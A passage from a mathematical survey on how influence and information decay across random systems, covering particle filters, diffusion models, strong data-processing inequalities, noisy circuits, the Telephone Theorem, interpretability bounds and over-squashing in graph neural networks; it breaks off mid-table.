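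Liu and Yin simulate a sequential process in parallel by fixing its random choices in advance. Each update gets random numbers that can be used to draw a value from any conditional distribution. With the same random numbers, two distributions at total variation distance δ yield the same value with probability at least (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). The algorithm guesses the whole history, recomputes every update simultaneously from the guess, and repeats until nothing changes. The final history is the one that the sequential process would have produced with those random numbers, so the simulation is exact.

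An error can survive k rounds only by passing along a chain of k updates in the right time order. The expected number of such chains is roughly n(2αT)^k/k!, where α now bounds the row sums but need not be below 1. As in the Lieb–Robinson bound, k! eventually outgrows the power in the numerator. Liu and Yin's theorem therefore requires only that some standard norm of the Dobrushin matrix be below a constant, and the number of rounds is then of order T + ln n.

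Dobrushin's condition is still useful for choosing T. With a million sites and α = 0.8, the copies merge to within ε = 0.01 by time 92. Reaching that time takes about 92 million updates in sequence or, by the estimate above, around 415 parallel rounds. For the Ising model, Liu and Yin obtain fast parallel sampling for any number of neighbours Δ, as long as (Δ − 1) tanh β < 1.

### Local particle filters

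Weather forecasters estimate the current state of the atmosphere from noisy measurements. A *particle filter* does this with N simulated states, called particles. At each time-step it moves every particle forward with the model's random dynamics, weights each one by how well it fits the new measurements, and draws a new set according to the weights.

In large systems, almost no particle fits all the measurements well. Rebeschini and van Handel illustrate this with d independent coordinates, where the probability density of each measurement lies between κ and 1/κ. Their bound on the error after one step is 2κ^(−2d)/√N, where N is the number of particles. With κ = 0.9 and d = 100, bringing the bound below 0.01 takes about 10^23 particles. Work they cite proves that the exponential growth with d is not an artefact of the bound.

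If the coordinates were independent, each could have its own filter. The *block particle filter* applies this idea to systems with local interactions. It divides the sites into blocks, weights the particles in each block using only that block's measurements, and draws the contents of each block independently. A new particle may therefore combine the western half of one old particle with the eastern half of another. This breaks the correlations across block boundaries, but if influence decays with distance, the resulting error should be small deep inside a block.

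The theorem makes two assumptions about probability densities. Each site's transition density must lie between ε and 1/ε, with ε above a threshold that depends only on the local geometry, and each measurement's density must lie between κ and 1/κ. The error in a set J of sites within a block is then at most

a |J| (e^(−b₁ r) + e^(b₂ B)/√N),

where |J| is the number of sites in J, r is their distance from the block's boundary and B is the number of sites in the largest block. The constants a, b₁ and b₂ depend on neither the elapsed time nor the total number of sites.

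The proof applies the comparison theorem to the whole history, treating each site at each time as a separate variable. Given all the other variables, each one depends only on its own measurement and on nearby sites at the previous, same and next time-steps. Working with the whole history also avoids assuming that correlations still decay after conditioning on the measurements, which can be false even when they decay without conditioning.

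Larger blocks reduce the boundary error but require exponentially more particles. In two dimensions, the best block width grows only as √(ln N), where N is the number of particles. Sites near a boundary keep an error of order 1, so the guaranteed average error falls only as 1/√(ln N). Going from a million particles to a trillion reduces that error by a factor of 1.4.

The assumptions are also severe. For a line with nearest-neighbour interactions, one step of the proof requires ε of at least 0.997, so each site's next value must be almost independent of everything before it. Rebeschini and van Handel say their threshold is almost certainly far from optimal and call the result a proof of concept. They report only that the filter worked quite well in simple simulations, even with blocks of a single site. But some threshold is unavoidable, because at a phase transition the boundary error need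 not fade inside the block. Deterministic chaotic models, which are common in weather forecasting, are a separate problem, because past errors never fade in them without added noise.

### From score errors to errors in single variables

For continuous variables, many modern methods use the *score*, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. The score's component for variable j is the rate at which the log density changes with x_j. If two variables are independent given all the others, neither appears in the other's score component, so when the dependency graph is sparse, each component is a function of only a few variables.

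An approximate score describes an approximate distribution, and a standard inequality bounds the Wasserstein distance between the two. The bound uses the length of the whole error vector, so it usually grows as the square root of the number of variables. Cui, Liu and Tong (2026), in *Stein's Method for Marginals on Large Graphical Models*, instead bound the error in the distribution of any one variable:

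largest error in one variable ≤ δ × largest average error in one score component.

With 10,000 variables, a score error of 0.01 in each, and constants equal to 1, the standard bound is 1 and the new bound is 0.01.

The constant δ plays the same role as the row sums of D in the comparison theorem. The proof uses *Langevin dynamics*, which moves each variable along its score while adding noise. Two copies with the same noise differ only because of their starting states. Summing the Jacobian blocks from every starting variable to one later variable, over all time, gives a bound on δ.

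Cui and colleagues give two conditions, either of which keeps δ independent of the number of variables. The first is that the log density curves downwards in every direction with curvature between m and M, and neighbourhoods in the graph grow only polynomially with their radius. The second is that each variable's own curvature exceeds the sum of its couplings by at least c, which gives δ = 1/c.

The two conditions can give very different results. Suppose each variable in a chain has its own curvature of 1 and is tied to each neighbour by a quadratic penalty of strength 10. The second condition gives δ = 1, because the penalties add as much to a variable's own curvature as to its couplings, whereas the first gives 82.

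Cui and colleagues also apply their bound to *score matching*, which learns a score from samples. If each component of the learned score depends only on a neighbourhood of variables, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy in each variable hardly depends on the total number of variables.

### Localized diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images or other data by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it, which requires the score of the data at every noise level. In *Localized Diffusion Models*, Gottwald, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the network for each score component read only the variables within graph distance r.

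Even when the original data have strictly local dependencies, adding noise makes each score component depend on distant variables. Gottwald and colleagues prove that this dependence decays exponentially with distance. They assume that the graph is known, that neighbourhoods grow polynomially and that the curvature of the log density lies between m and M. With κ = M/m, the best score of radius r has a squared error of at most a constant times

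(r + 1)^ν (1 − 1/κ)^(2(r+1))

per variable, added up over all noise levels. Here ν is the dimension of the graph, which is 1 for a line and 2 for a grid.

A small radius also makes the score easier to learn. The statistical error for N samples scales as N^(−2γ/(k+2γ)), where k is the number of inputs and γ measures how smooth the score is. With γ = 2 and a million samples, this factor is 0.002 for 5 inputs and 0.59 for 101. The best radius balances this error against the error from ignoring inputs outside the neighbourhood.

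In an experiment on a Gaussian chain of 101 variables with 1,000 training samples, a radius of 4 missed real correlations, a radius of 35 produced false ones between distant variables, and a radius of 12 gave the smallest error. The theorem's bound is far too loose to predict this best radius. The chain has κ of about 100, so the proof gives a decay factor of 0.99 per step, whereas the actual correlations shrink by a factor of 0.82 per step. With the theorem's constants, the error bound becomes small only at radii longer than the chain.

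A second experiment used 50 simulated time series of 50 steps each, from a model of interest rates. A radius of 0 lost the correlations between successive steps, and a radius of 20 made them too variable. Radii from 2 to 8 all worked well.

Localization failed when Gottwald and colleagues mixed series with two different long-run averages, 1.1 and 5.1. The model generated series that followed one average for a while and then switched to the other, and many values fell between the two, where the data had almost none. As with the two phases of a magnet, distant parts of a series carry information about which average it follows, and a small neighbourhood can miss that information. Giving the network the average of the whole series as an extra input restored good results at a radius of 2. When the two averages were closer, at 1.1 and 2.1, a radius of 4 worked.

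## How noise destroys information along a chain

Dobrushin's condition limits how far a change in one variable can shift the distribution of another. Another measure of influence in a random system is how much an observer can learn about an earlier variable from a later one. If every step adds noise, this information can fall exponentially along a chain, whatever the steps compute.

### Mutual information and data processing

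The *entropy* of a random variable measures the uncertainty about its value in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads with probability p has an entropy of

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the average amount by which learning Y reduces the entropy of X. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Let X be a fair bit and Y a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. Given Y, the remaining entropy of X is h(0.1) = 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

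Now let U → X → Y be a chain in which Y depends on U only through X. The *data-processing inequality* states that I(U; Y) ≤ I(U; X), so no processing of X can add information about U. It allows a step to lose nothing. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey a sharper version,

I(U; Y) ≤ η I(U; X),

where η depends only on the *channel*, the noisy step from X to Y. For a binary symmetric channel, which flips a bit with probability p, η = (1 − 2p)². With 10% flips, η is 0.64, and twenty such steps leave at most 0.64^20 of the information, or about 0.013%.

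The exact figure for a fair bit is 0.0096%, because the early steps lose more than the bound requires. The first step keeps 53% of the information, the second keeps 60% of what remains, and later steps approach 64%. Sun (2025) explains in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* that a channel passes on close to the fraction η only when the signal is already weak. Even a weak signal can lose more than this. An alarm that is on in one case in a thousand keeps only 22% of its information through the same channel, because false alarms far outnumber real ones.

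Some noisy channels have η = 1. With finitely many possible inputs and outputs, this happens exactly when some pair of inputs can never produce the same output. For example, if a channel confuses A with B but always transmits C correctly, a sender who uses only A and C can transmit a bit without error.

Gaussian noise can also have η = 1, even when the signal's average power is limited, because a sender can use rare inputs that are very far apart. Each step still loses information, but the fraction lost can be arbitrarily small, so exponential decay isn't guaranteed. Bounded signals avoid this problem. Suppose a tanh unit sends its output, which lies between −1 and 1, through Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The output distributions for any two inputs are at most 0.683 apart in total variation distance. Polyanskiy and Wu's survey includes a theorem that η is at most the largest such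 distance, so each step loses at least 31% of the information.

### Open paths through a network

In a network, information can reach a node by many routes. William Evans and Leonard Schulman bounded the total in their work on noisy circuits, and Polyanskiy and Wu restate the bound as a problem about random deletions. Each node v survives independently with probability η_v, the value of η for the channel from all its parents to v. The fraction of the information about a source that reaches a set of nodes V is at most the probability that a path from the source to V survives.

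The proof removes one node at a time, starting with the last. Let W be the last node, and let V be the other nodes that the observer sees. Given V, node W can reveal something new about U only through its parents, so the strong inequality gives

I(U; V, W) ≤ (1 − η_W) I(U; V) + η_W I(U; V, parents of W).

The probability of an open path satisfies the same rule with equality. With probability 1 − η_W, node W is removed and the path has to reach V. Otherwise W is present, and reaching any of its parents is enough. Repeating this step back to the source proves the bound.

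The deletions describe a simpler channel, while the real network keeps all its nodes. The simpler channel transmits its input perfectly with probability η and otherwise outputs a blank, so it passes on exactly a fraction η of the information. Polyanskiy and Wu show that a channel with coefficient η never conveys more information than this one.

A chain has only one path, which survives t steps with probability η^t, as before. For two independent noisy copies of the same bit, each with η = 0.64, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.36² = 0.87, which is an upper bound on the exact coefficient of 0.78. A cruder bound adds the survival probabilities of all paths, just as a power of the coupling matrix adds path weights. Here it gives 1.28, which is useless because the fraction of information retained cannot exceed 1.

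The sum over paths still gives a useful bound when noise is strong. Take a line of binary units, each of which computes any function of itself and its two neighbours and then flips the result with probability 0.25. Each unit has η = 0.25, and 3^t paths of t steps start from any one unit, so the sum is (3 × 0.25)^t = 0.75^t. After twenty steps, the entire line therefore contains at most 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of the information about that unit's starting value.

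### How much noise a circuit can tolerate

The same sum limits what a circuit of unreliable gates can compute. Suppose each gate has at most k inputs and flips its output with probability p, and the circuit computes a function of n bits with an error probability of at most e. For each input bit, fix the others so that the correct answer depends on it. The output must then carry at least 1 − h(e) bits of information about that input. A circuit of depth d has at most k^d paths from its inputs to its output, so adding up the requirements for all n inputs gives

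n(1 − h(e)) ≤ (kη)^d if kη > 1, and n(1 − h(e)) ≤ 1 otherwise.

If kη ≤ 1, extra depth cannot help. With 1,000 inputs, such a circuit has an error probability of at least 48% in its worst case. Reliable computation of functions with many inputs therefore requires k(1 − 2p)² > 1, which means

p < (1 − 1/√k)/2.

For k = 3 the limit is about 0.21. Noise below this limit still increases the required depth. For large n and high reliability, Sun's version of the bound implies that three-input gates need about 1.7 times the noise-free minimum depth at p = 0.1 and about 14 times at p = 0.2.

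These are limits on what is possible, and known designs don't reach them. John von Neumann's method runs three copies of a computation and takes a majority vote. If each copy errs with probability q and the voting gate flips its result with probability p, the new error probability is

p + (1 − 2p)(3q² − 2q³).

At p = 0.1, repeated voting on fresh copies brings the error to about 14.6% and holds it there, whereas the error on a single wire with the same noise drifts to 50%. When p is 1/6 or higher, voting never lowers the error. The table compares the general limit with the highest noise at which a majority vote can help.

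| Inputs per gate | Majority vote | Limit for any circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.211 |
| 5 | 0.233 | 0.276 |
| 7 | 0.271 | 0.311 |
| 101 | 0.438 | 0.450 |

*Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) cites a proof by Hajek and Weller that 1/6 is a true limit for three-input circuits in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. That proof does not cover the range from 1/6 to 0.21 when a gate's output can feed more than one other gate, and Sun lists whether the higher limit is optimal as an open question.

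### Width against depth

Makur and colleagues ask how large a network has to be to preserve one bit. In their model, each node takes the majority of three randomly chosen nodes in the previous layer, and each connection flips its bit with probability p. If p is below 1/6 and layer t has at least C ln t nodes, for a large enough constant C, an observer of any layer, however deep, can guess the original bit better than chance. In a tree, where each node has only one parent, the number of nodes per layer has to grow exponentially.

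The deletion bound explains why some growth in width is needed. If a layer has ten nodes with η = 0.64, the chance that all ten are deleted is 0.36^10, or about 1 in 27,000. The bound on the surviving information therefore falls by a factor of e about every 27,000 layers. A network of any fixed width eventually loses all the information, but the number of layers this takes can grow exponentially with the width.

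The random wiring also matters because it lets each node read from anywhere in the previous layer. On a two-dimensional grid, each node reads only adjacent nodes. Makur and colleagues conjecture that if every node on such a grid applies the same rule, the bit is always lost, however low the noise.

### Small influence without lost information

A deterministic network can keep all the information about its input even when changes in that input barely affect its output. For example, the rule x → x/2 shrinks any change to about a millionth of its size in twenty steps. If the starting value is 0 or 1, the final value is 0 or about 0.00000095, and an observer with perfect precision can tell which. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 at every step reduces the information about the starting value to about a billionth of a bit.

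Rounding can have a similar effect. The rule x → (x + 1)/2 also halves differences, and in exact arithmetic the runs from 0 and 1 never meet. In standard double-precision arithmetic, they become identical after 54 steps. Contraction thus bounds how large a difference a change in input leaves, and the system's noise or precision determines whether that difference can still be detected.

Information can be lost even when sensitivity is high. The rule x → 2x mod 1 doubles small changes but deletes the first binary digit of x. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the next value contains no information about whether x was above or below one half.

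### The Telephone Theorem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more general account of what information survives over long distances, called the Telephone Theorem after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. The theorem is part of a research programme on *natural abstractions*, which asks whether humans and AI systems learn the same summaries of the world because only certain information is useful far from its source. Erik, Leon and Lawrence state the theorem formally and prove it in *Natural Abstractions*.

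The setting is a graph of random variables. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates two parts of the graph, so that the parts are independent once the blanket's values are fixed. Let X be a variable in the middle, and surround it with nested blankets M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on. The argument then has four steps:

1. Anything that M_(n+1) reveals about X has passed through M_n, so X → M_1 → M_2 → ⋯ is a chain.
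2. By the data-processing inequality, I(X; M_n) never rises as n grows. It cannot fall below zero, so if it starts finite, it approaches a limit.
3. The loss from one blanket to the next must therefore approach zero.
4. If a step loses nothing, M_n and M_(n+1) give the same probabilities for X. Those probabilities are a quantity that an observer can compute from either blanket with the same result.

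Let f_n be the function that turns the values of M_n into probabilities for X, so that f_n(M_n) contains all the information M_n has about X. According to the theorem, f_n(M_n) converges in probability to a limiting random variable. Wentworth summarizes this as information being either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run. For example, if one bit passes unchanged from each blanket to the next and another flips 10% of the time at each step, only the first bit survives.

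Information is perfectly conserved only in the limit. Suppose step n flips a bit with probability 0.1/n². Every step is noisy, but the noise fades quickly enough that an observer any number of steps later can still guess the original bit correctly 85% of the time. The networks Makur and colleagues describe, whose layers grow with depth, also preserve information about the input, but they do so through redundancy, since every connection is equally noisy.

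### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem sets no rate for the loss of information, so it would hold whether the information vanished after three blankets or a trillion. Erik and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because useful abstractions apply at finite distances. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing nearby, but noise erases it long before it could matter in another galaxy, so a summary that kept only what survives in the infinite limit would omit it.

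A strong data-processing inequality gives a rate of information loss when every blanket loses at least a fixed fraction of the information it receives. In three-dimensional space, though, the number of variables in a blanket grows roughly with the square of its radius. The chance that random deletions remove an entire blanket therefore falls so fast that the deletion bound never guarantees that the information decays to zero. A useful rate would need further assumptions about how the variables interact.

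The theorem also doesn't imply that the surviving summary is small. If every blanket copies a million numbers exactly, all million survive. Wentworth once called the claim that distant information has a low-dimensional summary "basically proven", but Erik and colleagues object that the theorem doesn't address dimension at all. Wentworth has since accepted both criticisms, saying that the finite case was harder than expected and that the step to low dimension relied on intuitions from physics.

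The two sides still disagree about the choice of variables. Different blankets can give different summaries, and some of the programme's definitions of abstraction change when we describe the same system in other coordinates. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information, but their centre of mass and separation may share none. Wentworth replies that physical locality strongly favours some descriptions over others. That is plausible for patches of space, but physicists also routinely use centres of mass, and no theorem yet establishes which variables are right.

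Mutual information also does not measure how hard the information is to extract. Erik and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input, but an observer with limited computing power may be unable to use any of it.

### Bounding the effect of discarded detail

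*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) aims for a guarantee at finite scales in interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Current tools usually describe a network by a limited set of features and treat the remainder as noise, without bounding its effect. The proposal draws on *renormalisation*, a family of methods from physics that average out fine detail in stages and track which quantities still affect large-scale behaviour.

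The desired result is a bound on the influence of the discarded detail. If the coarse description is held fixed, no change to that detail can move a chosen output by more than ε. Unlike the Telephone Theorem, this bound would specify both the scale and the permitted error.

Testing on ordinary data cannot establish such a bound. Suppose a network's output is a + 1000b, and b typically varies by only 0.0001. Dropping b changes the output by about 0.1, which may look harmless. But on an unusual input where b is 1, dropping it changes the output by 1,000. A worst-case guarantee has to bound both how far b can move and how strongly the network amplifies it.

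Greenspan and colleagues have not yet proved that neural networks allow this separation between coarse and fine detail. In physics, distance or energy usually provides a natural scale, and interactions are mostly local. Networks have several candidate scales, including depth, the length of a text and the size of patterns in the activations, and it is unclear which, if any, keeps fine detail from affecting coarse behaviour. A poor choice can create long-range interactions. For example, removing some of the spins from the two-dimensional Ising model and computing the exact interactions among the rest produces long-range interactions that the original model lacked. Greenspan and colleagues expect the first rigorous results to come in toy models and under restricted conditions. They consider a probabilistic bound reasonably achievable, but a guarantee against rare, catastrophic behaviour would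 ideally provide a strict bound on everything discarded.

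## Graph neural networks and over-squashing

A graph neural network takes its coupling graph from the data, whereas in most neural networks the designer chooses it. The input might be a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, or a road map, with junctions as nodes. Each node holds a vector of numbers. In every layer, each node adds up or averages its neighbours' vectors and combines the result with its own vector to produce a new one, a procedure called *message passing*. After m layers, a node's vector can depend only on the input vectors of nodes within m edges, so m is the network's structural reach.

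### The sensitivity bound

Let h_v be the vector at node v. A common form of the layer is

h_v → σ(W₁ h_v + W₂ Σ_u A_vu h_u),

where σ is the activation function, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices that all nodes share, and A_vu is the weight on the edge from u to v, or zero if there is no edge. Suppose that σ has Lipschitz constant c and that both matrices have spectral norm at most w. In one layer, a change in h_u reaches node v through W₂, scaled by A_vu, and also through W₁ if u and v are the same node. The Jacobian block from u to v therefore has norm at most cw S_vu, with S = I + A. These numbers form a coupling matrix, so the sum over paths applies, and after m layers

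‖∂h_v(m)/∂h_u(0)‖ ≤ (cw)^m (S^m)_vu.

Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, introduced a bound of this kind for nodes that hold a single number.

The model factor, (cw)^m, is the same for every pair of nodes. The topology factor, (S^m)_vu, depends only on the graph and its edge weights. Doubling w multiplies the bound for every pair by 2^m, so a larger w raises the bound for distant nodes without favouring them over near ones.

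Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, let w be the largest single weight instead of a norm. Their model factor is then (cwp)^m, where p is the number of features per node, because a p × p matrix whose entries all equal w has norm pw. A wider network therefore has a higher bound if its weights don't shrink as it widens. In their experiments, wider networks carried a label over longer distances. That fits the bound, but a wider network also has more room to store the label.

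### A path and a binary tree

We can isolate the topology factor by leaving out the W₁ term and letting each node average its neighbours, so that A_vu = 1/d_v, where d_v is the number of neighbours of v. On a long path, every node away from the ends has two neighbours, so each step contributes a factor of 1/2. After r layers, the entry for a node r steps away is 2^(−r).

In a binary tree, the root has two neighbours and every node between the root and the leaves has three, one parent and two children. The entry from a node at depth r to the root is therefore (1/2) × 3^(−(r−1)). Topping and colleagues give this figure for networks in which each node also counts itself as a neighbour, but that extra neighbour brings the factor per step nearer to 1/4, so the entries shrink faster.

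| Distance r | Path, one node | Tree, one node | Nodes at depth r | Tree, all nodes at depth r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.0062 | 32 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.000025 | 1,024 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 10^−6 | 4 × 10^−10 | about a million | 0.00045 |

The last column falls because most walks through the tree turn back before they reach depth r.

Extra layers help on the path because they allow walks longer than the shortest one. For nodes ten steps apart, the entry rises from 0.001 after ten layers to 0.028 after thirty and 0.049 after a hundred. On the tree, extra layers can't raise the entry for a node at depth ten above 1/1,024, because all 1,024 nodes at that depth have equal entries and each row of the matrix sums to 1.

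Depth also changes the model factor. With cw = 0.95, the full bound on the path rises from 0.0006 after ten layers to 0.006 after thirty, then falls to 0.0003 after a hundred. Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues prove that the training gradients of such networks vanish exponentially with depth when the weights are small enough. They say an intermediate depth may help, but conjecture that for each graph and each limit on the weights and width, there is a distance beyond which no depth is enough.

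### What over-squashing means

Uri Alon and Eran Yahav introduced the term *over-squashing* in 2021. In many graphs the number of nodes within r steps grows exponentially with r, and a node has to compress all their messages into a fixed-size vector. Later work mostly defines the problem through derivatives. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026), a survey, uses the term for the regime in which the Jacobian block decays rapidly with distance. These are different problems, because a vector may be too small to hold all the messages even if each of them can still change it, and a message can fade with distance even if it is the only one on its path.

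The derivative version predicts which graphs are hard. Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues trained r-layer networks to carry a label between two nodes r steps apart on three graphs. At r = 10, the topology factor is 0.026 on a ring with extra cross-links, 0.002 on a plain ring and 0.00014 on a path attached to a clique, a group of nodes that all link to one another. All four architectures they tried did worst on the clique graph and best on the cross-linked ring. At the same distance, and so the same depth, an architecture could reach perfect accuracy on one graph and do no better than chance on another, so depth alone cannot explain the failures.

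### Edge curvature

Computing (S^m)_vu for every pair doesn't identify the part of the graph that causes the trouble. Topping and colleagues look for the responsible edges, using a discrete version of curvature from geometry. For an edge between nodes with d_i and d_j neighbours, both more than one, their *balanced Forman curvature* is

2/d_i + 2/d_j − 2,

plus positive terms for the triangles and four-cycles that contain the edge. It is 0 on a square grid, −2/3 inside a binary tree and positive in a clique. It approaches its lower limit of −2 when an edge is the only local link between two nodes with many neighbours.

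Their theorem concerns edges close to that limit. Suppose that an edge has curvature at most −2 + δ, where δ is below 1/√d for the larger number of neighbours d, and that few of its four-cycles share a node. Let i be the end with fewer neighbours, and let L be the product of the Lipschitz constants of a layer's message and update functions. Then there are more than 1/δ nodes two steps from i on which i's average influence after two layers is below

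L² δ^(1/4).

Suppose two hubs are joined by an edge, and each has 99 other neighbours that link to nothing else. The curvature of the joining edge is −1.96, so δ = 0.04. With L = 1, the theorem gives an upper bound of 0.45 on one hub's average influence over a set of more than 25 of the other hub's neighbours. The squared graph matrix's entry for the first hub and any one of these neighbours is 0.0007, so the curvature bound is more than 600 times too large.

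The theorem also covers only two layers, and it doesn't apply to the binary tree, the standard example of over-squashing. The tree's curvature of −2/3 would require δ to be at least 4/3, but δ can be at most 0.58 when each node has three neighbours. Curvature is better for finding edges that may be bottlenecks than for measuring how much influence they block.

### Effective resistance

A second interpretation of over-squashing takes the whole graph into account. If every edge is a one-ohm resistor, the *effective resistance* R between two nodes is the voltage needed to drive one unit of current from one to the other. Two nodes joined only by a path of six edges have resistance 6, and adding a second, separate path of six edges lowers it to 3. Resistance is also proportional to the *commute time*, the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from one node to the other and back.

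Black, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance*, bound the Jacobian block between any two nodes after any number of layers m:

(2L)^m (d_max/2) [(2/d_min)(m + 1 + μ^(m+1)/(1 − μ)) − R].

d_max and d_min are the larger and smaller of the two nodes' neighbour counts, and L is defined as before, except that the message function's constant is replaced by 1 if it is smaller than 1. μ measures how slowly a random walk's position becomes independent of its starting node, and is below 1 if the graph is connected and has a cycle of odd length. The bound is smaller when the resistance is higher.

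On a ring of 21 nodes, two nodes ten steps apart have resistance 5.2. With L = 1 and ten layers, the bound is about 87,000. In a network that only averages neighbours, the true influence is 0.001. The resistance term lowers the bound by only 6%.

A small upper bound proves that influence is weak, but a large one is uninformative because the influence could be anything from zero up to that value. A bound of 87,000 therefore doesn't show how well these nodes communicate, and raising the bound by lowering the resistance doesn't show that communication has improved.

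Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues compare a node's sensitivity to its own earlier states with its sensitivity to those of another node, and sum the difference over all layers and both nodes. If the weights are small enough and every path through the ReLU units is equally likely to be active, the average of this sum is bounded above and below by multiples of the resistance between the two nodes. One of these multiples depends on the graph, so the theorem is more useful for ranking pairs of nodes within a graph than for comparing graphs. For example, nodes ten steps apart have resistance 10 both on a path and in a binary tree, but after ten layers the influence on the path is about 40 times that in the tree.

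A small upper bound can still rule out classes of tasks. In *How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?*, Di Giovanni, Rusch and colleagues (2023) study outputs that depend on two nodes jointly, such as the product of their values, and measure this dependence with second derivatives. They prove that for some tasks a network with bounded weights needs more layers than the graph's largest commute time. On a path of 100 nodes, this means more than 19,602 layers.

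### Failure at a distance of two

Mishayev, Amir and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-Range Oversquashing* that over-squashing can occur between nodes two steps apart, whereas the readings so far treat it as a problem of long or poorly connected routes. In their Two-Radius problem, n source nodes and n target nodes all link to one central node. Each source has an identifier and a label, and each target must output the label of the source whose identifier matches its own. Two layers are enough to solve this in principle.

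The difficulty is the amount of information that has to pass through the centre. If the labels are all different, the sources can hold them in n! arrangements, and each arrangement requires different answers. The centre's states must therefore be able to take at least n! different values. If each feature is a number stored in b bits, the centre needs a total, over all layers, of at least

(n/2b) log₂(n/2)

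features. No bound on the size of derivatives contains this requirement.

The usual indicators also fail to detect the problem. The resistance between a source and a target is 2 for every n, and the curvature of every edge is 0 by definition, because each edge ends at a node with a single neighbour. With k central nodes, each linked to all sources and targets, the resistance falls to 2/k, which indicates better connectivity. But message passing treats these nodes identically, so they all hold the same vector and add no capacity.

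Mishayev and colleagues trained several networks with n between 10 and 200, using 256 or 1,024 features per node. The accuracy of standard message-passing networks fell as n grew. A transformer, which connects each target directly to every source, scored 100% throughout. GAT, a message-passing network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, reached about 90% at n = 200 with 1,024 features per node, but it needed more than 100 passes through the data to reach an accuracy the transformer reached in fewer than ten. Raising the number of central nodes from 1 to as many as 20 made a standard network perform worse.

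As n grew, accuracy dropped but the average gradient shrank only slightly, so vanishing gradients were not the cause. When the task was to carry one label around a ring, however, gradients and accuracy collapsed together, even though a fixed number of features is enough to carry the label any distance.

The sensitivity bound partly reflects the difficulty of the Two-Radius problem. If the centre averages its 2n neighbours, the topology factor from each source to each target is 1/(2n), or 0.0025 at n = 200. If the centre sums its neighbours instead, the factor is 1 for every n, yet the summing network that Mishayev and colleagues tested also got worse as n grew.

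The counting argument doesn't fully explain the failures either. For n = 200 and 32-bit numbers, it requires only 21 features, far fewer than the networks had. Mishayev and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty is learning to summarise a large unordered collection in one vector without distorting it. The experiment therefore shows that short distances and low resistance are not enough for success, but leaves open how often a lack of capacity limits a network.

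A common remedy for over-squashing is to add a *virtual node* linked to all the others, which puts every pair of nodes within two steps. In the Two-Radius problem, the virtual node only duplicates the centre. Adding it raised accuracy modestly for some values of n, but the network still failed at the larger values.

### Measuring range in trained networks

Over-squashing matters in practice only if real tasks need information from distant nodes. In *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, Bamberger and colleagues measure this need with the influence-weighted average distance introduced earlier. They prove that, for linear maps, it is the only measure that meets three simple requirements. One requirement is that a node that copies another node r steps away has a range of r.

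They applied it to the Long Range Graph Benchmark, a collection of datasets for testing whether networks can handle distant interactions. In one task, the nodes are patches of a photograph and the network has to identify the object in each patch. Message-passing networks ended with a range of about 2 to 3 steps, while networks with attention between all nodes ended with a range of about 10. The longer-range networks were also more accurate, which suggests that distant patches help.

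Two tasks on peptides, small protein-like molecules, gave the opposite result. Message-passing networks had a range of about 1 step and did best, while the networks with global attention had longer ranges and did worst. These tasks may therefore be mostly local, even though they belong to a long-range benchmark.

This inference is indirect because the measure describes a trained network, not the task. On an artificial task with a known range, the networks' range approached the task's range as their error approached zero, but no network comes near zero error on the real tasks. Bamberger and colleagues therefore rely on the correlation between range and accuracy across a handful of designs, which also differ in other ways.

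Liang, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying Long-Range Interactions in Graph Machine Learning*, avoid the uncertainty by building distance into the task. Their City-Networks are the road maps of Paris, Shanghai, Los Angeles and London, with 114,000 to 569,000 junctions and estimated diameters of 121 to 404 steps. For each junction, the neural network has to predict the road distance to the farthest point within 16 steps, as one of ten classes.

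Letting the networks see 16 steps away instead of 2 improved the accuracy of every design, even when the number of layers stayed at 16. Cora, a small citation network, did not show this pattern. Liang and colleagues also summed the absolute values of the Jacobian entries for all nodes at each distance. By this measure, distant nodes had more influence in the road networks than in citation networks. A square grid has 4r nodes at distance r, so the average influence per node can fall with distance even if the total does not.

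Liang and colleagues defined the road labels to depend on distant information, so these results don't show how common such tasks are. The dataset is still a useful test of whether a network can use distant information. *HOPPER* (2026), a newer graph model, is tested on it, as well as on synthetic tasks and Ising grids with long-range interactions.

### When rewiring helps

*Rewiring* adds, removes or moves edges before message passing begins, usually to shorten paths or widen bottlenecks. Saber and Salehi-Abari (2025), in *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies*, compared the same graphs before and after five such methods. They approximate one node's relative influence on another as the share of all walks ending at the second node that start at the first, and count the pair as over-squashed if this share falls as the number of layers grows. The table shows averages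 over six datasets for most methods and four for BORF, all with the task of classifying whole graphs.

| Method | What it does | Change in share of over-squashed pairs (percentage points) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGL | links nodes that a diffusion process connects strongly | −40 | −5.6% |
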